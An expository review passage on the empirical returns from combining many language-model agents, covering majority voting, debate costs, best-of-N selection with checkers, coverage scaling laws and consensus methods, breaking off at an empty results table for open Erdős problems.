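# Empirical Returns from Combining Many Language-Model Agents on One Task

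## What counts as combining agents, and how a gain is measured

A multi-agent language-model system runs several copies of a language model on one task and combines their outputs into a single result. Since 2022, researchers have moved from simple votes over repeated answers to debates, pipelines with assigned roles, and teams that split up a software project. Reported results range from large gains to losses, and much of that variation comes from what researchers choose to compare the team with.

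A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Its context is all the text it can see while it produces the next token: the instructions, the question, and whatever it has written so far. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* also counts thinking tokens, the intermediate reasoning that many newer models write before they answer. According to a University of Virginia guide, providers also set limits and prices in tokens, so tokens are the usual measure of compute. An agent is one running instance of a language model with its own context, with or without tools such as a web browser or a command line. Two instances of the same model count as two agents because neither sees the other's context unless something passes it along.

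Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, illustrated their method with a school problem about eggs. A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. Nine eggs remain, so she earns $18 a day.

If a model answers that question five times and always takes the likeliest next token, which researchers call greedy decoding, it will write much the same answer each time. Usually it draws each token at random instead, favoring likelier tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The University of Virginia guide gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the range for focused output and 0.8 to 1.0 for varied output. With some randomness, the five answers might be $18, $26, $18, $14 and $18. The $26 answer leaves out the eggs used for baking, and the $14 answer prices the seven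 eggs she uses instead of the nine she sells. Each of the five is a sample, meaning one independently generated answer to the same prompt (the input text).

When five answers disagree, they have to be combined into one. A vote keeps the most common answer, here $18, a method Wang and colleagues named self-consistency. Checking and selecting means testing every attempt, with unit tests, a proof checker or a model that scores attempts, and keeping one that passes or scores best. In a discussion or debate, each agent reads the others' answers and revises its own, for one or more rounds. Merging gives all the drafts to one more model call, which writes a new answer from them. Dividing the work means splitting the task among separate agents and assembling their results.

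Researchers disagree about whether a majority vote over independent samples counts as combining agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calls a system multi-agent only if at least one model call reads text that a separate line of calls produced. Under that rule, debate and merging are multi-agent, but five voters are one agent sampled five times, and so is a batch of attempts run through unit tests. *More Agents Is All You Need* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of independent samples plus a majority vote, counts the voters as a team. The vote is therefore both a way of combining agents and the baseline that a team of communicating agents has to beat.

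### Choosing what to compare the team with

A one-pass baseline is a single answer from a single agent, usually the greedy one. It takes little compute, but comparing a team against it can greatly overstate the benefit of communication between agents. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, Wang and colleagues found that Google's PaLM-540B got 56.5% right in one greedy pass and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples, with no text passed between them. So a forty-call system of almost any design might beat the single pass on that benchmark even if its communication contributed nothing or did some harm.

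A debate among agents can beat a single run and still do worse than a simple vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed an experiment by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) that covered 14 pairings of model and benchmark. One run got 67.0% right on average, and five agents debating for two rounds got 71.5%, which is 4.5 points higher. A plain vote over the answers the five agents wrote before reading each other's got 74.7%. The vote took less computation than the full debate, and the discussion after those first answers lowered the average by about three points.

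If a voting baseline gets only as many samples as the team has agents, the team still uses more compute, because debaters write several times and read one another's text. An equal-compute comparison gives the baseline the same amount of compute as the team, usually measured in tokens, to use on either more samples or one agent that thinks for longer.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares teams with a single agent that thinks longer. It fixes a budget of thinking tokens, the tokens used for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. The single agent gets the whole budget in one call, while a pair of debaters has to split it. The match is imperfect because reading another agent's message doesn't count toward the budget, which favours the team. An agent may also use less than its budget. The visible reasoning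 of Google's Gemini 2.5 models levelled off well below the requested budget, so Tran and Kiela added a second version of the single agent whose prompt asks for more analysis before the answer.

Exactly equal token budgets are rarely available, but they aren't always necessary. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, what a comparison can establish depends on which side used more tokens. If a baseline uses no more tokens than the team and ties or beats it, the team has no advantage at that budget, and no larger run is needed. Crediting the team with a gain requires a baseline that used at least as many tokens. If the team beats a baseline that used fewer, the question remains open. Beating one baseline with an equal budget doesn't rule out that another way of using the tokens would have done better. A more demanding test scores the single agent or the sample pool at many budgets and compares the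 team with the resulting curve at the team's own budget.

Time and tools are resources, as tokens are. Agents that work in parallel can use more tokens and still finish sooner, which may be a reasonable trade for someone in a hurry. Tools need the most care, because if the team is allowed to run unit tests and the single agent is not, the tests could account for the entire gain.

### What a debate costs, counted in samples

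A debate uses far more tokens than its number of agents suggests. In an audit of published comparisons, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent samples that would use as many tokens as the debate.

Suppose one sample costs c tokens of prompt and ℓ tokens of completion, the completion being the text the model writes. Let r be the completion's share, r = ℓ/(c + ℓ). A debate among K agents over T rounds makes KT model calls, and each costs at least what a sample costs. From the second round on, each agent also reads the K − 1 messages that its peers wrote in the round before, each of them ℓ tokens long. That adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives

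k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Suppose three agents debate for two rounds, with a prompt of 100 tokens and completions of 400, so that r = 0.8. The six calls use 500 tokens each, or 3,000 in total. In the second round, each agent also reads two 400-token messages, which adds 2,400 tokens. The debate therefore uses 5,400 tokens, as many as 10.8 samples. It should be compared with a vote over about eleven samples, not the three that a casual comparison would use.

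The reading term grows with the square of the team's size. A debate with five agents and three rounds uses as many tokens as 15 + 40r samples, or 47 at r = 0.8. The real figure depends heavily on text lengths. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran and logged a debate of that size that used about 22 samples' worth, and *PACE* advises measuring r from logs instead of guessing it. If each agent in the three-agent example also re-reads its own earlier message, the total rises from 10.8 samples to 13.2. If agents re-read the whole history every round, the total grows with the square of the number of rounds. The formula also counts tokens read and tokens written equally. Providers generally charge less for reading, so debate can compare somewhat better in dollars than in tokens.

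### More reliable, or able to do more

A team can score higher than one agent for two reasons. A reliability gain is a higher success rate on tasks the model already solves some or most of the time. Frontier extension means solving tasks that one agent almost never solves with any budget it can use.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave each model 32 fresh attempts at every task in two sets of command-line jobs, the kind of test that can distinguish gains in reliability from frontier extension. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with openly available weights, completed a task called mlflow-register in 29 of its 32 attempts, so more copies of it can only improve reliability on that task. If failures are independent, three attempts at that rate all fail less than once in a thousand tries, and with a checker that recognises success, the task would almost always be completed.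 Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough for a consumer device, failed all 32 attempts at another task, token-auth-websocket, which GLM-5.2 completed 26 times. A team of Qwen3.5-9B agents that regularly completed this task would be a candidate for frontier extension.

Teams of agents may only be more reliable than a single agent, or they may also extend the frontier of what can be solved. If they only add reliability, they are limited to tasks that a single agent already solves occasionally, so the thousandth copy adds almost nothing and further gains require a better model. If they extend the frontier, that limit no longer applies, and a large enough group of ordinary agents might do what none of them could do alone with any amount of time. A benchmark average can't distinguish the two, because a ten-point rise could come from either. The theoretical version of the question uses optimization power,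 which Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* defines as the improbability, in bits, of getting an equally good or better outcome by random selection. Whether the bits of many agents add up is discussed near the end.

In practice, the two kinds of gain are hard to tell apart. Zero successes in 32 attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%, at 95% confidence. In October 2025, the research institute Epoch AI reported results from repeated runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems whose answers are nearly impossible to guess. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs (*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 2025). Each doubling of the runs added less than the one before, from 5.4 points for going from one run to two down to 1.5 points for going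 from 16 to 32. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

That looks like a limit, at least for that model, but a later round of runs gives a reason not to declare such limits too early. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, ten extra runs of GPT-5.4 on the hardest tier produced a solution to a problem that no model had solved before.

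Epoch AI also offers a toy model that blurs the distinction further. A problem has ten steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. A full attempt succeeds about once in a thousand tries, so an even chance of one success takes 709 attempts, and Epoch AI would still count the problem as within reach. If a checker can confirm each step before the next begins, each step takes two tries on average. The job then takes about twenty step-attempts, compared with about seven thousand for an even chance of success without the checker. The checker only makes the steps more reliable, but on an ordinary budget the result would look like a team solving a problem that one agent could not. Whether real tasks break into steps that can be checked this way is a separate and probably harder question.

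Counting a problem as solved because at least one of 32 runs got it right also assumes there is a way to identify the correct run. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) distinguishes coverage, whether a correct answer is reachable at all, from selection, whether the model's most common answer is the correct one. On the easier of the two command-line benchmarks that Suvarna and colleagues used, an average attempt by Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 42.0% of tasks, while at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 85.0%. The score was 54.2% when Qwen3.5-9B itself picked the attempt to submit, and 64.6% when GLM-5.2 picked from the same attempts.

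The mlflow-register task shows how much the score can depend on how the final attempt is chosen. Qwen3.5-9B completed the task once in 32 attempts and then rated 31 of the 32 as successes, so its choice was right about 3% of the time, no better than chance. GLM-5.2, choosing from the same attempts, picked the successful one every time. When no checker exists and a vote selects the answer, extra samples cannot raise the score above the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

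## Majority voting over samples from one model

Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022, building on chain-of-thought prompting. That technique puts a few worked examples in the prompt so that the model writes out its own working before it answers. For most of the arithmetic benchmarks, they used the same eight hand-written examples. The model answers each question 40 times, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7. A short program then extracts the final answer from each output and returns the most common one. The method needs no training and no second model to judge the answers.

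Majority voting works if correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer and mistakes tend to scatter across different ones. In the duck-egg problem, several sensible methods all give $18, whereas different mistakes give different numbers. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to its output. The best weighted version scored 74.1% on GSM8K with PaLM-540B, about the same as the 74.4% from an unweighted count.

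That 74.4% was 17.9 points above one greedy answer. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 also gained 17.9 points, from 60.1% to 78.0%. Weaker models gained less. Google's LaMDA-137B went from 17.1% to 27.7%, and UL2-20B from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues plotted LaMDA's accuracy on several benchmarks at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 samples. Accuracy kept rising with more samples, but the curves flattened early, and Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten samples to get most of the gain. The 17.9-point gain took roughly forty times as much generated text as one answer.

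Two years later, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *More Agents Is All You Need*, studied the effect of the number of samples. They dropped the requirement for a chain-of-thought prompt and voted over up to 40 samples. For programming tasks, where two correct programs rarely match word for word, they picked the program whose text overlapped most with all the others. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 35% to 59% for Llama2-13B, from 54% to 74% for Llama2-70B, and from 73% to 85% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Some other gains were much smaller, such as Llama2-70B's rise from 12% to 13% on a task that involves tracking the pieces in a chess game.

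"More Agents Is All You Need" mainly claims that performance scales with the number of agents, and that a small model with enough votes can match a larger one. On GSM8K, Llama2-13B needed about 15 samples to match Llama2-70B. But the larger model answered only once in that comparison, and with 40 samples each, it led by 15 points. Returns also diminished with more samples, as the 13B model gained about 19 points from its first 15 samples and only about 5 from the next 25.

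### The formula for a majority, and a mixed set of questions

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p. For an odd number of samples N, the chance that the majority is right is

P(N) = Σ C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N − k), summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N samples are right. If p is 0.7, five samples give a correct majority 84% of the time and eleven give one 92% of the time. As N grows, P(N) goes to 1 whenever p is above one half. It goes to 0 whenever p is below one half, because the vote then settles on the wrong answer.

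A benchmark contains questions of both kinds. Suppose that half of its questions have p = 0.7 and half have p = 0.4.

| Samples | Accuracy where p = 0.7 | Accuracy where p = 0.4 | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.550 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.577 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.584 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.546 |
| 101 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.510 |

Accuracy peaks at eleven samples, has fallen below the single-sample accuracy of 0.55 at 41 samples, and approaches 0.50 as more are added. If each sample had a 0.55 chance of being correct on every question, a single sample would be just as accurate, but a vote over eleven would reach 0.63, and accuracy would approach 1 as more were added. So the average accuracy of one sample isn't enough to predict how voting will change accuracy.

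The peak occurs because, as samples are added, the gains on the easier questions (p = 0.7) shrink faster than the losses on the harder ones (p = 0.4). Two extra samples can change the result only if the vote was decided by one vote, and such close votes are more common on the harder questions. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) includes a proof that gives the exact sizes. Going from N to N + 2 samples produces a gain on the easier questions proportional to 0.4 × 0.21^M and a loss on the harder ones proportional to 0.2 × 0.24^M, where M = (N + 1)/2. The values 0.21 and 0.24 are p(1 − p) for the two groups, and 0.4 and 0.2 are twice the distance of p from one half. The gain is larger up to the step from 9 to 11 samples, and the loss is larger after that.

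When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if it is the most common. Voting therefore tends to select whichever answer the model gives most often, which explains the ceiling on a vote's score mentioned earlier.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Chen and colleagues found this pattern in a real model. They ran GPT-3.5-Turbo on several multiple-choice benchmarks and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. On AVERITEC, a set of 500 fact-checking questions with four possible verdicts, accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of calls grew from 2 to 1,000. On one easy question, the model chose the right verdict 67% of the time, so a large vote almost always gets it right. On one hard question, it chose the right verdict 34% of the time and one wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a vote over 1,000 calls almost never gets it right.

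Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested how often voting lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, using at least 64 samples per question from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the losses were limited. A question that the model answers correctly one time in five can lose at most 20 points, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points.

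Voting could be limited to the questions where it helps. Using the right answers to choose the best number of samples for each question would have raised Qwen's accuracy to about 49%, although Bahuguna estimates that several points of that come from choosing and scoring on the same samples. Without the answers, agreement among samples is a natural signal, so Bahuguna accepted an early majority when at least three quarters of the first eight samples agreed and voted over all 64 otherwise. This saved samples but scored no better than always voting. Even where agreement was highest, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. Wang and colleagues had found that agreement correlated closely with accuracy on GSM8K, so agreement seems to be a much better guide on school arithmetic than on questions this hard.

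### Smaller gains on stronger models

By 2025, several of the benchmarks on which voting had looked good were close to solved. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) retested the method on two Google models with up to 20 samples, using a second model call instead of a plain count to pick the most consistent answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points while using about 20 times as many tokens. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, Flash-Lite's accuracy peaked at around 10 samples and dipped slightly beyond 15. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 98% to 99.2% with three samples and 99.6% with 15, the last using about 15 times as many tokens.

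Loo concludes that voting has become wasteful as a default. The cost figures support that, but the accuracy figures are weaker evidence. Flash-Lite answered only 250 questions, so a gain of 0.4 points is a single question, and a slight dip could easily be chance. Pro's gain of 1.6 points cut its error rate from 2% to 0.4%, which might justify the extra samples when mistakes have serious consequences.

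Loo attributes the dip to extra samples adding noise on problems a model already solves. Extra samples shouldn't hurt a plain vote on those problems, because they make the majority more reliable whenever each sample is more likely right than wrong. Althoubi (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, with eight samples from each of eight open-weight models. In every comparison, the chance that voting gave a wrong answer to a problem the model mostly got right was between 0 and 0.2%. If Flash-Lite's dip was real, the model that picked the answers is a more likely cause than the extra samples.

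Althoubi's data also suggest why the gains shrink. Four of the eight model setups had a reasoning mode, which produces thinking tokens, switched on or built in. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight added 1.1 points for these four and 3.5 points for the others. But the reasoning models already scored about 95 to 96% with one sample, so they had much less room to improve. In both groups, voting removed a quarter of the errors made with one sample. On this evidence, voting still works on strong models, but they make fewer errors for it to fix on the benchmarks researchers usually use.

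The same numbers suggest that extra compute may be better used for longer thinking than for more samples. The best non-reasoning model scored 90.2% on MATH-500 with one sample, so a gain of 3.5 points would still leave it below the weakest reasoning model, which scored 94.8%. The comparison is only suggestive because Althoubi didn't match tokens between the groups.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) gives voting a fairer test at equal compute. Each method could generate at most 960 tokens per question, either as one greedy answer or as three samples of up to 320 tokens each. On MuSiQue, another benchmark of questions that combine several facts, voting changed accuracy by less than a point for both Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B. On GSM8K it raised Llama's accuracy by 2 points and lowered Ministral's by 16, a drop that Hu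 and colleagues attribute to a badly chosen temperature. The 320-token cap might also have cut some answers short. Three samples is a small vote, but these results show little sign that splitting a fixed number of tokens among several samples beats using them for one answer.

Voting can also fall short with very small models. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a five-sample vote with one greedy answer on two models of at most a billion parameters, at full and reduced numerical precision. The net effect of voting ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. On 3% to 10.5% of questions, the greedy answer was right and the vote was wrong. Most of those wrong answers won with only one or two of the five votes.

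Stronger models still gain a lot from voting on tasks they often get wrong. In *Aviary* (2024), a study of agents that use scientific tools, voting over repeated runs added about 20 points on two sets of multiple-choice biology questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 89% on one of them, compared with the best earlier published score of 67%. *Aviary* excluded failed and unsure runs before counting votes, so voting may not account for the whole gain.

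Stopping once the answers converge can avoid some of the sampling. Loo cites work by Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) in which this cut the number of samples by up to 7.9 times and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. Even with early stopping, the last few voters add little accuracy for the tokens they use. In *EMS* (2026), enlarging a pool of voting agents from 9 to 13 on GPQA raised token use by 29.9% and accuracy by 1.52%.

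### Whether a vote can solve anything new

A vote can only return an answer that at least one sample contains. Wang and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of four words after seeing examples with only two. Voting over 40 samples left accuracy unchanged for UL2-20B at 0.0% and LaMDA-137B at 8.2%, but raised it for PaLM-540B from 65.8% to 70.8%. Li and colleagues saw a similar limit when they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to estimate sums of products with increasingly large numbers. The gain from voting grew with difficulty at first, then tapered off at the hardest setting. They attribute this to the task exceeding the model's reasoning ability.

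Voting mostly improves reliability, but on questions with many possible answers it can also pick the right answer when most samples are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time and still wins the vote because its wrong answers vary. Suppose the other 70% is spread evenly over seven wrong answers, at 10% each. The right answer is then three times as common as any other, and a vote over a hundred samples will pick it more than 99% of the time. With only two possible answers, a model that is right 30% of the time would lose almost every such vote. Given enough samples, even a right answer that appears in 5% of them could win if no wrong answer appears in more than 1%.

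This isn't frontier extension as defined here, because one agent does find the answer some of the time. But a researcher who tried each question only once or twice could easily mistake it for that. Bahuguna's largest gains must be cases of this kind, even though GPQA offers only four options, because a question can't gain 66 points from voting unless a single sample was right at most 34% of the time.

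The exception seems to be uncommon in practice. Althoubi looked at problems where fewer than half of the eight samples were right and counted how often the most common answer was nevertheless correct. It was correct on 9.8% of them for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could be chance. There is better evidence that reasoning makes mistakes scatter less. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3-32B model with its reasoning mode on and off, and with the mode on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same MATH-500 problem agreed rose from 30% to 49%. The direction was the same for the smaller Qwen3-8B and on all five benchmarks. If that holds for other models, the exception will get rarer as more models reason before they answer. It also means that a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks, as Hu and colleagues found on MuSiQue, where three identical answers were right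 only 52% of the time for Llama and 74% for Ministral. (How many independent voters such a group is worth comes up again with larger teams.)

Voting can also lower accuracy when answers are open-ended, because correct answers, like wrong ones, may differ from one another. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), a web-browsing agent voted on its next action at every step, and its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with twenty. The paper suggests that differently worded versions of the same action split the vote.

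In Yang and colleagues' small-model experiments, voting over five samples sometimes replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one. In 42% to 67% of those cases, at least one of the samples was correct, so a checker that could recognise a correct answer could have picked it. The experiments used only five samples, so it isn't clear how often the right answer would have won a larger vote.

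## Many attempts and a checker that picks the right one

If a checker can recognise a correct answer, only one of the attempts has to be right. Researchers call choosing an answer this way best-of-N selection, where N is the number of independent attempts. Its score can't exceed coverage, the share of tasks on which at least one attempt is right.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage at very large N. It used 128 problems each from GSM8K and the harder MATH collection, and 130 competition problems written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose proof checker verifies every step. It also used programming-contest problems from CodeContests and real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite. Two Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at every math and programming-contest problem. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each bug report, where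 one attempt takes many rounds of searching and editing files.

Coverage rose on all five tasks. DeepSeek's rose from 15.9% of bugs with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. Gemma-2B, a very small model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests with 10,000 attempts. Some of the gain remains after accounting for cost. Five DeepSeek attempts per bug fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. But these scores rely on the benchmark's tests to pick out the working fix, and developers with a new bug usually have to write their own tests.

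The scores of these 2024 models are out of date. The more lasting finding is how little of the coverage ordinary selection methods could recover. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority vote, by a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. With 10,000 samples, that method chose a wrong answer on more than half of the problems even though a correct one was among the samples.

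Coverage can also overstate a model's ability, because on the two sets of word problems an attempt counted as correct if its final answer matched, whatever the reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama's correct GSM8K solutions and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. They did not check the reasoning of Pythia-160M, a tiny model whose coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% to 57%. Many MATH answers are short numbers, so 10,000 tries probably produced many lucky guesses.

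### From one problem to a whole benchmark

Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.001, at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 1% of the time, and at least one of a hundred about 9.5%. A thousand attempts give 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, and three thousand give 95%. The chance of success is about 63% for any small p when the number of attempts N is 1/p, because (1 − 1/N)^N is close to 1/e, or 0.37. Each extra attempt multiplies the chance of failure by 1 − p, so on a single problem that chance falls exponentially.

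The average failure rate over a benchmark falls much more slowly. Brown and colleagues found that coverage often grew by a roughly constant amount each time they multiplied the number of samples by ten. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by how p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, varies across problems. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failure after N attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^N, which is exactly 1/(N + 1). For large N, doubling the attempts roughly halves the unsolved share, which is a power law, although the chance of failure on each problem still falls exponentially.

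After N attempts, the problems that remain unsolved are mostly those where a single attempt succeeds with probability p below about 1/N, so the unsolved share depends on how many very hard problems there are. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to N^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the unsolved share also implies a density of this form near zero. (Strictly, their result is for the negative logarithm of coverage, which is almost equal to the unsolved share when coverage is high.) Doubling the attempts halves the unsolved share at b = 1 but removes only about a fifth of it at b = 0.3.

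Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the Pythia models' attempts at the 128 MATH problems. For each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, at a rate specific to that problem. The distribution of single-attempt success rates had the predicted tail near zero. On synthetic data, fitting this distribution predicted the power-law exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the coverage curve.

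Such a fit can't show whether the hardest problems are solvable at all. A problem with no successes in 10,000 attempts might have p = 0.00001 or p = 0, and the theorem assumes a smooth density with no problems at exactly zero. If some problems do have p = 0, the curve levels off below 100%. None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts per problem, and extrapolating from MATH would not have helped there.

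### How a checker's mistakes limit the gain

Suppose a checker passes a correct attempt with probability s and a wrong one with probability f. If the system returns an attempt that passes, the chance that it is right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If p is again 0.001 and the checker passes every correct attempt and 1% of wrong ones, then about one correct attempt and ten wrong ones pass out of a thousand, so the system returns a correct answer about one time in eleven. A million attempts wouldn't improve that, because the ratio of correct to wrong attempts that pass would stay the same. Reaching 91% requires a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a tenth of p. The checker therefore has to be more accurate on harder problems, where correct answers are rarer.

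Rejecting correct work does less damage than accepting wrong work. If s is one half and f is zero, the system needs about twice as many attempts to reach the same success rate, but the checker doesn't cap that rate.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested checkers of varying quality on a small model's 32 attempts at each of 512 GSM8K questions. Selecting with a perfect checker scored 77.2%, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt. Flipping 10% of the checker's verdicts at random cut the score to 53.1%, and flipping 30% cut it to 28.7%. With half the verdicts flipped, the score was 21.1%, about the same as not selecting. A checker that checked only the answer's format did no better, at 21.3%.

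Proof checkers come closest to f = 0, since Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. But they can reject or never receive correct work, because a model may find a valid argument and fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an OpenAI model's 18-page resolution of a well-known geometry conjecture took 1.2 million lines to formalise. This was mainly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

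Unit tests sometimes reject correct programs and accept wrong ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, solutions that the dataset lists as correct failed the tests. Wrong programs can also pass, because a fixed set of tests covers only some of the possible inputs. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program that passed a benchmark's whole test suite and then failed on a newly generated input.

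Having a model write more tests doesn't necessarily help, because if it has misread the task, the additional tests repeat the mistake. *Verification Trap* (2026) used a model's tests to select among 64 candidate programs when the tests and programs rested on the same false premise. Going beyond five tests barely reduced how often a wrong program was chosen when a correct one was available.

Learned scorers are even less reliable, though they have improved since Brown and colleagues' reward model, which stopped benefiting from more samples at around 100. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), a trained scorer choosing among 32 samples made errors on 3.1% of the Countdown arithmetic puzzles that had both right and wrong samples, compared with 24.7% for a majority vote. A few lines of code can check a Countdown answer, so the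 result doesn't show that scorers work where no other checker exists. A scorer's error rate also depends on which model generated the answers, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends measuring it again whenever that model changes.

### Agreement as a substitute for a checker

When nothing can test an answer, the obvious fallback is to trust the one that most samples or models agree on. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five open-weight models on yes/no questions. It used 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 100 each on facts, common sense and forecasts of events after the models' training data ended. Each model answered every question 25 times, and a pooled version combined all 125 votes per question.

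None of the five ways of combining answers consistently beat a single sample. Majority voting raised GPT-OSS-20B from 74.0% to 79.9% on the factual questions but lowered GPT-OSS-120B from 11.7% to 8.7% on the expert questions. On the forecasts, every method scored about as well as chance.

One of the five rules is meant to find the right answer when the majority is wrong. Each respondent answers the question and predicts the vote, and the rule picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted. Suppose 80% of people answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the average prediction was that 92% would. The answer "no" is then surprisingly popular, and it is correct, since the capital is Harrisburg. The rule needs a minority who know the truth and expect to be outvoted, which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues rarely found among language models. On the expert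 questions, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time.

They attribute the failures to shared errors. On 53% of the MATH problems that more than one model got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer. When models had to choose among four options after reading a string of random characters, some pairs still agreed well above chance. When models share errors like this, adding votes mostly increases confidence in the answer rather than its accuracy.

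The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the title. The question sets are small, and models scored far below 50% on the expert questions, so voting was bound to do badly there. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call yes/no questions the most favourable case for polling, but if most samples get such a question wrong, the vote must be wrong too. They also suggest that combining answers works in mathematics because checkers filter out the wrong ones, which doesn't fit PaLM's 17.9-point gain on GSM8K from voting alone.

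Choosing the answer that several different models agree on may work better than choosing the answer that one model gives most often (self-consistency). In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model generated candidate answers, and a panel of models from other families chose the answer they agreed on. When DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the candidates, the panel beat self-consistency by 8.3 percentage points on a set of olympiad problems, 2.6 on GPQA and 20 on a 2024 mathematics competition. That competition has only 30 problems, so the 20-point gain is six more correct answers. If a panel includes models stronger than the one that generated the candidates, some of the gain comes from the stronger models' knowledge.

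### Open mathematics problems with a proof checker

Unsolved mathematics is a good place to look for frontier extension, because no model can have memorised the answer and a proof checker makes false positives very rare. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures from the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose them for interest and difficulty from the 652 problems that were still open on the website he runs. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. A separate program, Comparator, runs where the model can't reach it and checks that the submission proves the exact statement and relies only on Lean's standard axioms.

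Five models each got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, its failed attempts exceeded the limit, costing between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices, which excluded a third solution that cost $405.

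They then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and some changes to the agent's setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

| Problem | Result | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
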